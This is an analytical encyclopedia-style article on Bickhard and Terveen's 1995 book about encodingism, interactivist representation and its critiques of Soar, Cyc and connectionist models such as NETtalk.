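# Bickhard and Terveen's Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science (1995)

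## The book and its argument that representation cannot rest on encoding

*Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* is a book by the psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard and the computer scientist Loren Terveen. Elsevier published it in March 1995 as volume 109 of the series Advances in Psychology, with the subtitle *Impasse and Solution*. Bickhard was then at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, and Terveen worked on human-computer interfaces at AT&T Bell Laboratories. The impasse in the subtitle is a single assumption about representation, the way a state inside a mind or a machine can be about something else. Bickhard and Terveen argue that almost everyone working on AI and cognition shared this assumption, and that research based on it cannot produce a machine that represents anything for itself.

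Two traditions dominated the field at the time. Symbolic AI treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to explicit rules. Connectionism trains networks of simple, neuron-like units on examples until they give the right outputs. Bickhard and Terveen think both make the same mistake, though supporters of the two traditions saw them as rivals.

The book has five parts and sixteen chapters. Part I (chapters 1 to 6) presents the general critique. Part II (7 and 8) presents Bickhard and Terveen's alternative, interactivism, and its implications for the foundations of mathematics. Part III (9 to 13) returns to the critique in more detail, with chapters on representation, language, learning and connectionism. Part IV (14 and 15) sketches new architectures, and Part V (16) is the conclusion.

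Bickhard also published the central argument separately while the book was in preparation. *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993) gives the fullest version, and *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* gives a much shorter one.

### Encodings and encodingism

An encoding represents something by standing in for content that is specified elsewhere. In Morse code, the standard example, three dots stand for the letter S and three dashes for O. The code is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots and dashes but not letters. Bit patterns are useful for a similar reason, since a computer can store and rearrange them faster than is possible on paper. In both cases the encoding changes the form of a representation that somebody already had.

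Bickhard and Terveen accept all of this. They object to encodingism, the assumption that all representation, or its most basic form, consists of encodings. Their position is like accepting cheques as payment while denying that an economy could exist in which every account held only cheques drawn on other accounts.

On Bickhard and Terveen's view, representational content is lacking. Content is whatever makes a representation of a dog represent a dog rather than something else or nothing at all. It also makes a representation capable of being true or false.

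Many encodings are less obviously stand-ins than Morse code is. A cross on a map marks a church for a reader who knows what the cross means, and Bickhard points out that it stands in for an idea in the reader's head. Similarly, a programmer may stipulate that a variable represents the temperature of a room. The programmer has to think of the temperature to do this, and the variable's content comes from that thought, even though the stipulation seems to link the symbol directly to the world.

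### Why failed models prove little

In their first chapter, Bickhard and Terveen ask how anyone could refute a programme, meaning a research tradition with shared assumptions, rather than a single model built within it. When a model fails, its builders can blame the model and build another. According to Bickhard, encodingism has long been protected in this way because researchers took it to be the only possible account of representation, and so treated each difficulty as a fault in one version of it. There is always another version to try, and Bickhard compares the search to exploring an infinite set of blind alleys one at a time, which can never show that all of them are blind.

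Only an argument in principle can refute encodingism. In geometry, for example, people failed for some two thousand years to trisect an arbitrary angle with ruler and compass, but only Pierre Wantzel's proof in 1837 showed that the construction is impossible. But if many failed models cannot refute encodingism, they cannot give the refutation much support either, and one bad premise is enough to defeat the whole case.

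### The incoherence argument

If X stands in for Y, and Y for Z, then X takes its content from Y, and Y from Z. This chain must end somewhere, because in an endless chain no element would have any content to pass up. So there must be a bottom layer of representations whose content doesn't come from other representations.

According to encodingism, the bottom layer also consists of encodings. An encoding in that layer cannot get its content from another encoding, or it would not belong to the bottom layer. If it supplies its own content, its definition is "X represents whatever it is that X represents", which would hold equally well if X represented nothing. If its content comes from a representation that is not an encoding, then encodings are not basic and encodingism is false. That leaves the bottom element with no content. But an element with no content is not an encoding, and encodingism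 requires this one to be an encoding. Bickhard and Terveen therefore charge encodingism with incoherence, which is a stronger charge than error.

X might instead get its content from a correspondence, a causal or statistical link between X and something outside the system. Most researchers mean this when they speak of neural or sensory "encoding", and Bickhard calls it the most seductive route into encodingism.

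His answer has two parts. "Correspondences are cheap", he writes: every lawful regularity in the universe supplies them without limit, and hardly any of them are representations. A tree's rings correspond to its years, but the tree represents nothing. The more important part is that a system can have a correspondence without knowing what it corresponds to. When certain patterns of light fall on a frog's eye, certain patterns of activity occur in its retina and brain, and the frog flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. A physiologist who observes both the light and the activity can treat the activity as a code for the light. The frog has only the activity. If it also knew what the activity corresponded to, it could use the activity as an encoding, but it would then already have the representation of the light that needed explaining.

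So a system can be in factual correspondence with something without knowing what that thing is. Nearly all the serious disagreement about the argument is over whether representation requires that knowledge.

### Scepticism and the problem of new representations

Chapter 3 covers the consequences of this circle, which Bickhard and Terveen also find in some much older problems. If encodings are our only access to the world, we can check an encoding only against other encodings, so we never find out whether any of them is accurate. This is the classic argument for scepticism. Bickhard thinks the reasoning is valid, but that philosophers should have concluded from it that our basic representations are not encodings. Idealists respond to the sceptic by giving up the outside world and keeping the representations. This removes the question of accuracy, but gives them no better explanation of how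 representations get their content.

A related circularity concerns where representations come from. The psychologist Jean Piaget objected to the idea that knowledge is a copy of the world because one would have to know the world already to make the copy. Encodingism allows new representations only by combining existing ones, as when a system puts together "unicorn" from "horse" and "horn". It cannot get its basic elements this way, since they are not combinations of anything. Bickhard compares the position to theories that explained fire by a substance called phlogiston and heat by a fluid called caloric. Those theories could describe mixtures of their substances but could not explain where the substances came from.

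There were no representations shortly after the Big Bang and there are some now, so they must have arisen out of things that were not representations. If encodingism makes that impossible, every animal with a mind is a counterexample to it.

This is perhaps the most persuasive of the corollaries, since it does not depend on intuitions about what frogs know. But it counts only against theories that do not explain how their basic elements get their content. Theories that derive content from causes or natural selection do offer an explanation, right or wrong, and new causal links and new products of selection appear all the time.

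### Innate ideas, sensors and observers

Chapter 4 considers attempts to avoid the problem. One comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the critic Bickhard returns to most often. Fodor argues that learning a concept means testing hypotheses about what it applies to, and that nobody can frame such a hypothesis without already having the concept. He concludes that basic concepts cannot be learned and must all be innate. Bickhard accepts that learning cannot produce new basic encodings, but thinks the defect is in Fodor's idea of representation rather than in learning. If the obstacle is logical, evolution cannot produce them either.

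That reply is incomplete. Fodor's circle arises because, on his account, learning consists of forming and testing hypotheses, and evolution does not form hypotheses. A genetic change might produce a structure whose causal relations give it content. To rule this out, Bickhard needs to claim that causal relations cannot give a structure content, so the case against innatism depends on the case against correspondence.

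Another proposed solution appeals to the senses. Strictly, transduction is the conversion of one form of energy into another, as when the retina turns light into electrical and chemical activity. Many psychologists also use the word for the production of the first encodings, from which the brain infers everything else. Bickhard argues that Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn slide from the first meaning to the second in a 1981 paper against James Gibson's theory of perception. They begin with the fair point that a visual system is useless unless its states vary with the light, then conclude that it must transduce "that the light is so-and-so". That conclusion requires a state with content, something that could be true or false, and nothing in the physics of the retina gets from covariation to content. Bickhard seems plainly right that there is a gap, whatever may turn out to fill it.

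The remaining option is for someone outside the system to supply the content. Designers do this with computers, and scientists do it with animals whenever they label a pattern of neural activity by what tends to cause it. But the content then exists for the designer or the scientist, not for the system. This is easier to miss with frogs than with computers, because a computer's labels are arbitrary, while the frog's correspondences are real and we take it for granted that a frog represents something. In Bickhard's view, a trained neural network is in the same position as the frog's retina. Training gives it correspondences, but the people who trained it, not the network, know what its states correspond to.

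### Must a system have access to what its states are about?

Most of the philosophers who have tried to explain content in natural terms would agree that stand-ins cannot be basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes its subject as mainly "original" intentionality, aboutness that does not derive from other aboutness, which is what the bottom layer needs. These philosophers disagree with Bickhard and Terveen about the frog. They hold that a state is about flies because of what causes it or what it is for, and that the frog need not know either. If they are right, the bottom layer has a source of content, contrary to the incoherence argument.

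On the simplest such theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The theory fails because it implies that a state can never misrepresent anything. If a piece of paper blowing down the street triggers my "cat" state, the paper is one of its causes, so the state represents cats or paper, and I have made no error. A better theory has to specify which causes determine what a state represents.

Fred Dretske started from what he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, in the circumstances that normally hold, the probability of C given R is 1. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but no longer does if squirrels start ringing doorbells. Indication alone cannot be wrong, so Dretske added function. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it acquires that function when evolution or learning recruits it to indicate. A pineal gland that no longer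 secretes melatonin still has the function of secreting it, and a state can likewise fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating.

Ruth Millikan also relies on selection, but looks at the part of a system that uses a representation, its "consumer". David Papineau discusses the example of monkeys' calls in *Teleosemantics* (2016). When one monkey calls and others respond, the call's content is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. Fodor's theory doesn't appeal to history. Suppose a horse on a dark night triggers someone's "cow" state. Fodor says that horses can trigger this state only because cows do, whereas cows would still trigger it if horses never did. On his account, this one-way dependence makes the state a representation of cows.

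None of the three requires the organism to know its selection history or to work out which causes depend on which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that theories from function are not usually theories of how we grasp or understand meanings. Millikan goes further and calls the demand for access a mistake. In the title essay of *White Queen psychology and other essays for Alice* (1995), she attacks "meaning rationalism", roughly the idea that thinkers can tell from the inside what their thoughts mean, and argues that rationality is not in the head.

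Bickhard and Terveen reply in chapter 9 that such theories select the right correspondence only from an observer's standpoint. A state of the retina corresponds to surfaces in front of the animal, but also to the light they reflect, to quantum events in the retinal cells and to electron activity in the surfaces. A biologist may be able to tell from function or history which of these matters to the animal's survival. That would settle the content, Bickhard argues, only if all the correspondences were already representations and the task were to choose among them. He also offers a counterexample to Fodor. A signalling molecule docks on a receptor at the surface of a cell and sets off a process inside. A poison that mimics the molecule can also dock there, but only because the receptor responds to the real one. This dependence runs one way, as Fodor requires, but nothing in the cell represents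 anything.

The counterexample does damage Fodor's theory, at least as a sufficient condition for representation. The complaint about observers is harder to assess. The kidney had its function before there were biologists to discover it, and Dretske and Millikan would say the same of a frog's visual states. A fact may need an observer to discover it without being a fact only for observers. The objection therefore depends on a further requirement, that content be available to the system that has it, and the other side denies this requirement.

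Bickhard's later paper *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* gives an independent reason for the demand. It uses Millikan's own example of a lion that pops into existence by accident, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in the zoo. On Millikan's theory, the zoo lion's heart has a function but the accidental lion's heart has none, because the accidental lion has no ancestors. Yet the two animals will behave in exactly the same way. History therefore makes no difference to what either lion can now do, and Bickhard concludes that content which consists in history has no causal effects. He adds that organisms plainly detect some of their mistakes and learn from them, although none can consult its evolutionary past to do so.

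Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the lion. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says these theories are controversial for the same reason, that they let an organism's past affect the content of its present thoughts, and that their advantage over rival naturalistic theories is their treatment of error. Bickhard has a strong point if content has to be part of the machinery that produces behaviour, but if content explains why that machinery exists and what counts as its working properly, it is natural for content to depend on history.

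The functional theories also face a problem that doesn't depend on Bickhard's argument. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. If a bar magnet is held above them, they swim up and die. It is unclear whether something in the bacterium has then misrepresented where the mud is or correctly registered the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both functions, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field. Dretske raised this case against his own theory and proposed that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting a thing can represent it determinately. That seems to exclude innate perception, and he later dropped the requirement. So it is doubtful whether function picks out a single content, even for an observer who knows the whole history.

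Much of the argument depends on what "access" means. If a system had to have a belief about what each of its states is about, every representation would need another one behind it, and no theory could meet the demand, Bickhard's included. Bickhard's requirement is weaker. He writes that for a system to know what an element represents is for it to be able to use the element in the appropriate way. But Millikan's consumers use representations too, so the two sides are closer than the charge of incoherence suggests. And in Bickhard's own account, the content of the most basic representations is only implicit. An organism acts in a way that will succeed if certain conditions hold, without explicitly representing those conditions. It can find out whether its action worked, but it need not be able to tell what in the world made the action work. The argument about the frog appeared to require considerably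 more than this.

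## The alternative: representation as an indication of possible interaction

If encodings cannot be the most basic representations, some other kind must be. It must get its content from processes that are not yet representations, and it must let the system detect when a representation is wrong. Bickhard and Terveen propose interactivism in chapter 7. Roughly, a system represents its surroundings when it indicates which interactions with them are possible and what would result. The idea belongs to pragmatism, the tradition that explains thought through action. Bickhard's *Why Children Don’t have to Solve the Frame Problems* traces it from Charles Peirce and William James to Piaget.

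### From final states to content

Suppose that part of a system interacts with its environment and then stops in one of several possible final states. The course of the interaction depends partly on how that part works and partly on the environment. Some environments would leave it in one state and some in another, so the final state sorts environments into kinds. Bickhard and Terveen call this differentiation.

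Each final state also defines the class of environments that would produce it. The definition is implicit because nothing in the system lists the members or describes what they have in common. Mathematicians define "point" and "line" in the same way, as whatever satisfies the axioms of geometry.

So far there is only correspondence, without representation. Bickhard classes sensory receptors and trained neural networks as passive differentiators, which take in signals but do not act on the source.

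A subsystem's final state gains content when another part of the system uses it. In the book's example, subsystem T77 can end in state S13 or S120. A second subsystem, T94, has a goal and two strategies for reaching it. T94 runs strategy St3972 if T77 has ended in S13, and strategy St20 if T77 has ended in S120. The arbitrary labels keep the reader from supplying a meaning that the system lacks.

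Suppose subsystem T77 lightly pushes whatever is in front of a robot, ending in state S13 if the object yields and S120 if it doesn't. Another subsystem, T94, has the goal of crossing the room. After S13, T94 selects strategy St3972, which drives straight on, and after S120 it selects St20, which steers around the object. We describe the object as yielding, but the robot has only the two states and what follows from each.

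The content lies in the link from S13 to St3972, which implies that an environment of the S13 kind is also one where St3972 will work. S13 has no content on its own, so if another subsystem used it to select something else, it would contribute to different content.

The implication can be false, for example if the box gave a little under the light push but is wedged against a wall, so the robot can't get any further by driving straight on. T94's goal is then still unmet. This is a condition inside the system, and it can switch T94 to another strategy or start learning. Bickhard and Terveen call this error for the system, because nobody outside has to notice it. However, the failure doesn't reveal its cause, and a success is only weak evidence that the implication will hold again, because the next S13 environment may be different.

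Bickhard describes the two halves of the model as contact and content. Differentiation gives a system contact with its environment through an interaction that has already happened, while content concerns what the system could do next. On this account, a frog that sees a fly is in contact with the fly but represents only an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, not the fly itself.

### Goals without representations

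Bickhard and Terveen argue that T94 can pursue a goal without representing it, because a goal can be a mere switch. If T94 had to represent its goal, the model would explain one representation by assuming another. When an animal's blood sugar drops below a certain level, for example, the drop itself can turn on the processes that lead to feeding, and they stay on until the level rises. The switch responds to blood sugar directly, so the animal need not represent either its current level or the level it needs.

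Bickhard explains in the 1993 paper why a switch that stays on counts as a failure and not just as one more physical event. He defines a function as a contribution to a process's own persistence. A flame, for example, helps maintain the high temperature it needs to keep burning. Some systems have several ways of keeping themselves going and can switch between them as conditions change. A paramecium comes close to this. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, and tumbles into a new direction when the concentration falls. If such an organism makes the wrong switch, its survival is at stake whether or not anyone is watching. Unlike Millikan's functions, Bickhard's depend on what a process does now and not on its ancestry.

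Bickhard accepts that even single-celled organisms could have representation in this minimal sense. He counts this in the model's favour, because a capacity that could exist only in a complicated form would be unlikely to evolve.

The account suits organisms better than machines. If crossing a room does nothing to keep a robot in existence, it is unclear why missing that goal is a failure for the robot and not only for its owner. Yet Bickhard says that the organisation needed for representation is, in principle, easy to design and build. Either a designer's goals are enough, which makes the account depend on an outside party again, or the machine needs some stake of its own in the outcome.

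### What this adds to correspondence

Fodor's example of a "cow" state that a horse can trigger on a dark night shows why error for the system matters. If the state represents whatever it corresponds to, it means "cow or horse on a dark night", so it isn't wrong when a horse triggers it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It arises because a correspondence either exists or doesn't, whereas a representation can exist and still be wrong.

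Fodor's one-way dependence gives a theorist grounds for saying that a person who takes a horse for a cow is mistaken, but the person cannot use it to discover the mistake. Bickhard and Terveen distinguish what triggers a state from what the state indicates. A horse may trigger the state, but the state might indicate that walking up with a bucket and stool will lead to milk. If the person tries this and gets no milk, the indication is false, and the person has discovered this without comparing the state with the animal that caused it.

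So the model easily allows for error, but it is less successful at accounting for the content "cow". The state implies only that the animal will support certain interactions, and a water buffalo might support them just as well. Bickhard's discussion of the frog contains a similar case. He mentions in passing that tossed BBs, the small metal pellets from an air gun, would also support tongue-flicking and eating. A frog that swallows a pellet has therefore made a mistake only if it also anticipated some later result, such as nourishment, that the pellet cannot provide. That may be right about frogs, but someone with the concept of a cow seems able to mistake a perfect imitation for a cow even if no interaction ever exposes the error.

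### The situation image and the frame problem

Real organisms have far more than two strategies. One final state may indicate many possible interactions. For example, seeing a glass indicates that one could drink from it or throw it. Indications can form chains, where doing one thing would make another possible. They can also depend on context, so that the same final state indicates different interactions after different histories. Bickhard and Terveen use the term "situation image" for the system's whole web of indications about what it could do now and next. On this view, perception changes the web rather than producing a picture of the scene.

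The web also has to account for objects. A child can look at a toy block from several sides, turn it, chew it or drop it. Each of these interactions can lead to any of the others, if necessary after the child turns the block. This pattern stays the same through many other interactions, such as throwing the block across the room or putting it in a chest, but burning the block destroys it. Bickhard, in *Is Cognition an Autonomous Subsystem?*, proposes that for an infant or a monkey an object is just a closed pattern of this kind that stays the same through other interactions. Much of this comes from Piaget's work on the first two years of life. Such patterns extend the web beyond what is in view. When you are in another city, you assume you can reach your living room by taxi and plane until you learn otherwise.

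This account still allows for encodings. As a shortcut, a system can define a stand-in for part of its web of indicated interactions and work with that instead. Like any encoding, the stand-in takes its content from what it stands for, but that part of the web already has content without taking it from another representation.

Bickhard and Terveen also claim that the model removes the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969 while considering how a robot could keep track of the effects of its actions. If the robot moves a book, the book's location changes, but its colour and the walls stay the same. A program that reasons from explicit statements needs some way to establish this, and every rule has endless exceptions. For example, the book's colour will change if it passes through a shower of paint, unless the robot carries an umbrella, and the walls will not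 stay put if the book was resting on a switch connected to a bomb.

Bickhard argues that the list is needed only because encodings have to make their content explicit. An indication that an interaction will end in a certain state presupposes whatever conditions would make it end that way. There can be any number of these conditions, and the system does not have to state any of them. Similarly, people readily recognise insults though nobody could list all the circumstances in which a remark would be insulting.

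This does seem to remove part of the problem. A system that relies on the floor holding doesn't need separate beliefs that the floor is not made of paper, that nobody has sawn through the joists, and so on. But the frame problem is also about updating. Bickhard says that the links between indications are explicit even though the conditions behind them are not, so when something happens the system must change the right links and leave the others alone. His rule is that a pattern remains available as long as no indication has arisen that would destroy it. To apply the rule, a system must be able to tell which events would destroy which patterns. McCarthy and Hayes's robot had the same problem of relevance, and using linked indications instead of a list of sentences doesn't make it any easier to allow for the bomb under the book.

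### Timing and oscillators

Bickhard and Terveen argue in Chapter 8 that Turing machine theory is an inadequate basis for the study of representation because it leaves out timing. A Turing machine, the abstract device that mathematicians use to define computation, works in steps, and the theory fixes their order but not how long they take. On their account, representation arises in interaction with the world, which requires acting at the right moment. Someone catching a ball can make every movement in the right order and still miss it by moving half a second too late.

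In chapter 15, Bickhard and Terveen propose an architecture with timing built in. Its elements are oscillators, processes with their own rhythms, which modulate one another by altering each other's ongoing activity. Switching a process on or off is the extreme case of modulation, and switches are enough to build a Turing machine, so the architecture would have at least as much computing power as one.

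The premise about Turing machines is correct, but engineers have long worked around the limitation by giving computers clocks and deadlines, and such computers fly aircraft. The argument therefore bears on which mathematics can describe an interactive system. It gives much less reason to think that an ordinary computer could not be one, and Bickhard himself says that standard programming devices are enough for the basic model.

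Bickhard and Terveen develop some parts of the theory much further than others. The minimal case, in which final states select strategies that can fail, is definite enough to program. For objects, they name two properties that a web must have, closure and invariance, but don't explain how a system would build such a web out of raw interactions. They also say little about how the situation image is updated. They propose oscillators as the kind of machinery needed, but nobody could build a working mind from the description. In the 1993 paper, Bickhard acknowledges that he has tried to capture only "the most minimal property of genuine representation".

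### Whether the outcome is itself an encoding

A critic can object that the model assumes what it is meant to explain. To indicate that an interaction will have a certain outcome, a system apparently needs something that stands for the outcome, which would be an encoding.

Bickhard and Terveen reply that the outcomes are internal states of the system, and that these can affect its processing without being represented. Bickhard shows how this could work using subroutines and pointers, two ordinary programming tools. A subroutine, a self-contained piece of program, carries out the interaction. A pointer, an address in the machine's own memory, marks the subroutine as available, and other pointers mark the internal states in which it may end. If the system runs the subroutine and ends in some other state, the indication was false. The machine is built with access to its own memory. It has no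 such built-in access to cows, so pointers cannot explain how a symbol refers to them, but the model uses pointers only for subroutines and internal states.

This reply works, but it means accepting that the system only checks one internal state against another, and so has no better access to what its states are about than Dretske's or Millikan's frog does. Interactivism still has an advantage over their theories, because it requires that a mistake be able to have an effect inside the system that made it.

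### Absent and abstract things

It is easier to see how possible actions could give content to a thought about a glass within reach than to a thought about Julius Caesar or the number seven. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call a task "representation hungry" if it seems to require internal representations. Keeping track of a predator that has gone behind a rock is an example.

Bickhard agrees that this may require an internal state that tracks the predator, but he denies that the state represents it. The metal strip in a thermostat tracks the temperature without representing it. The animal may instead represent its routes of escape. He also points out that things that don't exist are a harder problem for his opponents. There are no unicorns, so a thought about unicorns has nothing to correspond to.

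For numbers and other abstractions, Bickhard suggests a hierarchy. A system that interacts with the world has properties of its own, and a second system could represent those properties by interacting with the first. Suppose an animal tries a latch three times before giving up. The number of attempts is a property of the process in the animal's control system, and a higher-level system could differentiate runs of three from runs of two. A third level could do the same to the second, and so on without limit. This at least gives a system something to interact with when it represents an abstraction, but much more is needed to explain how it could represent that there are infinitely many primes. Representing Caesar is a separate problem, since no system at any level can interact with him.

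Some philosophers think that representation requires correspondence after all. In *Action guidance is not enough, representations need correspondence too*, Gładziejewski (2015) criticises theories that he calls action-centric. As he describes them, they deny that representation is a relation between a vehicle and the thing represented, and hold that a state represents because it helps to select or guide a system's actions. He argues for a theory that combines guidance with correspondence. The natural model is a map, which can guide a walker only because its layout matches that of the streets. The walker can also use it at home to plan a walk in a town they have never seen.

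Bickhard extends his case against correspondence to structural matches, which are just as common and leave just as little room for error. He adds that a match runs in both directions, whereas representation does not, since a table does not represent anyone's idea of it. These are good arguments against the view that matching is sufficient for representation, but a two-factor theory also requires guidance, which can account for direction and error. In an article on predictive coding, the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory input, Gładziejewski describes structural models that guide action, work at a distance from their objects and allow the system to detect its errors, which is the feature Bickhard insists on.

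*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) takes two questions from the philosopher William Ramsey: what makes a state function as a representation at all, and what gives it its particular content? Interactivism answers the first well. A state functions as a representation because it indicates what the system can do, and that indication can be wrong. Its answer to the second works well for tongue-flicking but explains less as the subject matter becomes more remote.

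The gap between the two sides may also be smaller than it looks. If a child's web of indications for a block is accurate, its links match the ways one can get from one view of the block to another. The web then corresponds in structure to the possible interactions with the block, though not to the block's shape as such. Bickhard allows that correspondences help to explain why a system's indications tend to be right, but he denies that they supply any of the content. It is hard to see why this distinction matters for the glass in front of you. But when you think about a town you have only read about, almost nothing except the structure of your web makes the thought about that town rather than another, so his denial is much harder to defend.

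## What the book says about AI research, from Soar to neural networks

Bickhard and Terveen spend much of the book on particular projects, although they hold that failed models cannot refute a programme. They chose projects that were prominent, had failed in an instructive way or were moving towards an interactive view. This selection can't show how widespread encodingism was, but it can show what problems the assumption causes in practice. Some of those problems would matter even to someone who agrees with Dretske or Millikan about the frog.

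### Soar

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, had proposed that a machine able to store and manipulate symbols has everything general intelligence requires. Soar was an attempt to build such a machine. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) presented it in *SOAR* as an architecture for general intelligence, a fixed set of mechanisms that would serve for any task.

Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which consists of the task's possible states and the operators that turn one state into another. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the states are the arrangements of the tiles and the operators are the moves. Soar's long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules that propose and rank moves. When the rules don't determine the next move, for instance because two moves look equally good, Soar sets a subgoal of choosing between them and treats this as another search, perhaps trying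 out each move in its working memory. It then forms a new rule from the features of the situation that led to the choice. The next time those features occur, the rule picks the move at once. Soar's designers called this chunking, and *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steir, Laird and colleagues, 1987) reported experiments with it on a broad range of tasks.

Bickhard and Terveen object that chunking saves time but creates no new representation. Each new rule uses only the features and operators that a programmer has already supplied. After learning a thousand chunks, Soar may solve the tile puzzle much faster, but it still represents only tiles and positions.

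An old puzzle shows how much this can matter. The task is to cover a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. It is impossible, because each domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour. Anyone who thinks of the colours can see this in seconds. But if a programmer describes the board to Soar only by rows and columns, chunking will speed up the search through possible placements without ever introducing colour, even though colour can be defined in terms of rows and columns.

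Soar's designers gave a partial answer in 1987, when they showed that chunking could memorise facts from outside as well as speed up reasoning from what Soar already had. The new facts still had to be expressed in the programmer's vocabulary.

Someone could accept this objection without the incoherence argument, since they could believe that Soar's symbols have good content and still want to know where new ones will come from. Clancey (1993) makes a similar complaint in *Situated Action*, but for a different reason. He thinks that researchers confuse the symbols people write, speak and imagine with the structures in their brains, and so reduce learning to rearranging a vocabulary that the modeller has supplied. He still values symbolic models as descriptions of behaviour. Bickhard and Terveen go further and deny that Soar's symbols represent anything for Soar, a claim that does depend on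 the incoherence argument.

Soar's development continued after Bickhard and Terveen criticized it. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a version with semantic and episodic memories, reinforcement learning and a spatial-visual system.

### Cyc

Doug Lenat thought that AI programs failed mainly because they had too little knowledge. In the 1970s he wrote AM, a program that started with elementary ideas about sets and formed new mathematical concepts by modifying and combining the ones it had. It got as far as prime numbers and then stopped finding interesting concepts. Lenat concluded that a program needs a huge stock of ordinary knowledge before it can keep learning. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project whose staff wrote common-sense facts by hand in a logical language, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. He expected Cyc to eventually have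 enough knowledge to learn the rest largely by reading.

Bickhard and Terveen argue in reply that although the Babylonians had a good deal of mathematics, nobody could have produced modern mathematics by recombining their concepts. A Cyc containing every Babylonian concept would therefore have left out most of what later mathematicians thought about, and one containing every modern concept would presumably leave out future ideas in the same way.

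The example is less decisive than it looks. Mathematicians can now define numbers, functions and nearly everything else they study using only logic and one basic relation, membership in a set. So a tiny vocabulary can express a great deal if the ways of combining its terms are powerful enough. Bickhard and Terveen could reply that somebody still had to arrive at the idea of a set, and that the axioms of set theory define membership only implicitly, much as a final state defines a class of environments. That reply is fair, but it shifts the dispute to how people acquire a few powerful concepts, and leaves open how much a machine could do once it had them.

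AM's difficulty may also have had little to do with vocabulary. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, points out that a program can easily generate endless true theorems from a given set of axioms, but that it is hard to determine which ones human mathematicians would find interesting. If this was AM's problem, it needed a better way to choose which combinations to pursue, and new basic concepts would not have provided one.

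The Babylonian example, like the objection to chunking, concerns how concepts grow and does not depend on the incoherence argument. The incoherence argument supports a different criticism, that a larger store is no better than a small one because every entry depends on others for its content. If someone replaced each word in Cyc with an arbitrary string, always the same string for the same word, the program would draw the same inferences, but a human reader would no longer know what they were about.

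Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023. By then it held tens of millions of hand-written statements, but it still could not educate itself. Bickhard and Terveen expected this, but so did critics who simply thought nobody could write down common sense fast enough.

### Connectionism

Neural networks offer a way to avoid the problem of vocabulary. In the usual method of the time, a training algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the strengths of the connections between units to reduce the difference. As a result, nobody has to decide what the units between input and output should respond to.

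NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in the 1980s, learned in this way to pronounce English text. It received seven letters at a time and was trained to produce the sound of the middle one. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined the trained network, they found that its intermediate units formed one family of patterns for vowels and another for consonants, though nobody had programmed them to separate the two.

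Bickhard and Terveen consider this ability to form new ways of sorting inputs an advance. Soar's programmers and Cyc's staff had to supply the categories, whereas a network can develop categories that its designers had not thought of. But researchers usually then said that the patterns represent vowels and consonants. Bickhard and Terveen consider this another case of encodingism, because only the researchers know what the patterns correspond to.

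The objection here depends entirely on the incoherence argument. Training arguably recruited NETtalk's patterns because they helped to distinguish sounds, which makes them good candidates for representations on Dretske's theory. A connectionist who accepts such a theory has no reason to stop calling the patterns representations.

Bickhard and Terveen also judge a network more by how it is used than by what it is made of. Suppose an engineer replaced the robot's pushing subsystem, T77, with a trained network that sorted camera images, and the network's two outputs selected the two strategies for crossing the room. The sorting would be passive, but as part of the larger system it would contribute to content just as T77 did.

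### Learning from error

In chapter 12, Bickhard and Terveen extend the criticism from what networks represent to how they learn. A passive mind cannot simply receive knowledge from the world. Bickhard argues that a learner could not be sure of constructing only correct knowledge unless it already had that knowledge, so it has to try things out and discard what fails, much as natural selection works on variations. This requires detecting errors, and a system that only receives inputs cannot make any because it produces no output that could be wrong.

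Networks such as NETtalk produce outputs, but people supply the standard for judging them. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained NETtalk on words whose correct pronunciation they already had, and the algorithm measured how far each answer was from the correct one. This works well when somebody has the right answers, but it doesn't explain how anyone could learn something that nobody yet knows. Bickhard and Terveen say that error supplied by a designer leaves this problem unsolved.

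An error signal can be legitimate even if it comes from outside the learner. Babies evolved to feel hunger and pain, and they learn from both. But hunger only signals that something is wrong, and the baby must find out what would help, whereas NETtalk's training signal contained the correct sound. The objection is strongest against training like NETtalk's and weaker against reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a score for how well it did and must discover how to do better. Even in reinforcement learning, a designer usually decides what earns a good score.

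Jeffrey Elman's 1990 work is harder to fit into the argument. He trained a network to predict the next word in a stream of simple sentences. The next word itself showed whether each prediction was right, so nobody had to label the data. The network's internal patterns came to separate nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. Language models now learn by the same kind of prediction on a much larger scale.

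Elman's network made predictions, and its own input showed when they were wrong. However, it did not act on anything, and a separate algorithm used the errors to change its connections. If that algorithm counts as part of the system, the system detected its own errors and learned from them; otherwise, the network only had outside help. Bickhard and Terveen show that learning needs something that can fail, but a prediction can fail without being an action on the world.

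These questions about learning arise whichever theory of content is right, so this is one of the more useful parts of the book for readers who reject its main argument.

### Language as action on a shared situation

If thoughts are not encodings, we also need to replace the usual view that a speaker encodes a thought in words and a hearer decodes the words to recover it. Bickhard and Terveen propose that an utterance operates on a social situation that the participants share, and changes it. If someone leaving a party says "I'll drive", a friend may hand over the car keys and somebody else may decide to have another drink. The same words would have quite different results at the start of a golf lesson. Similarly, the instruction "add three" has no result until it is applied to a number.

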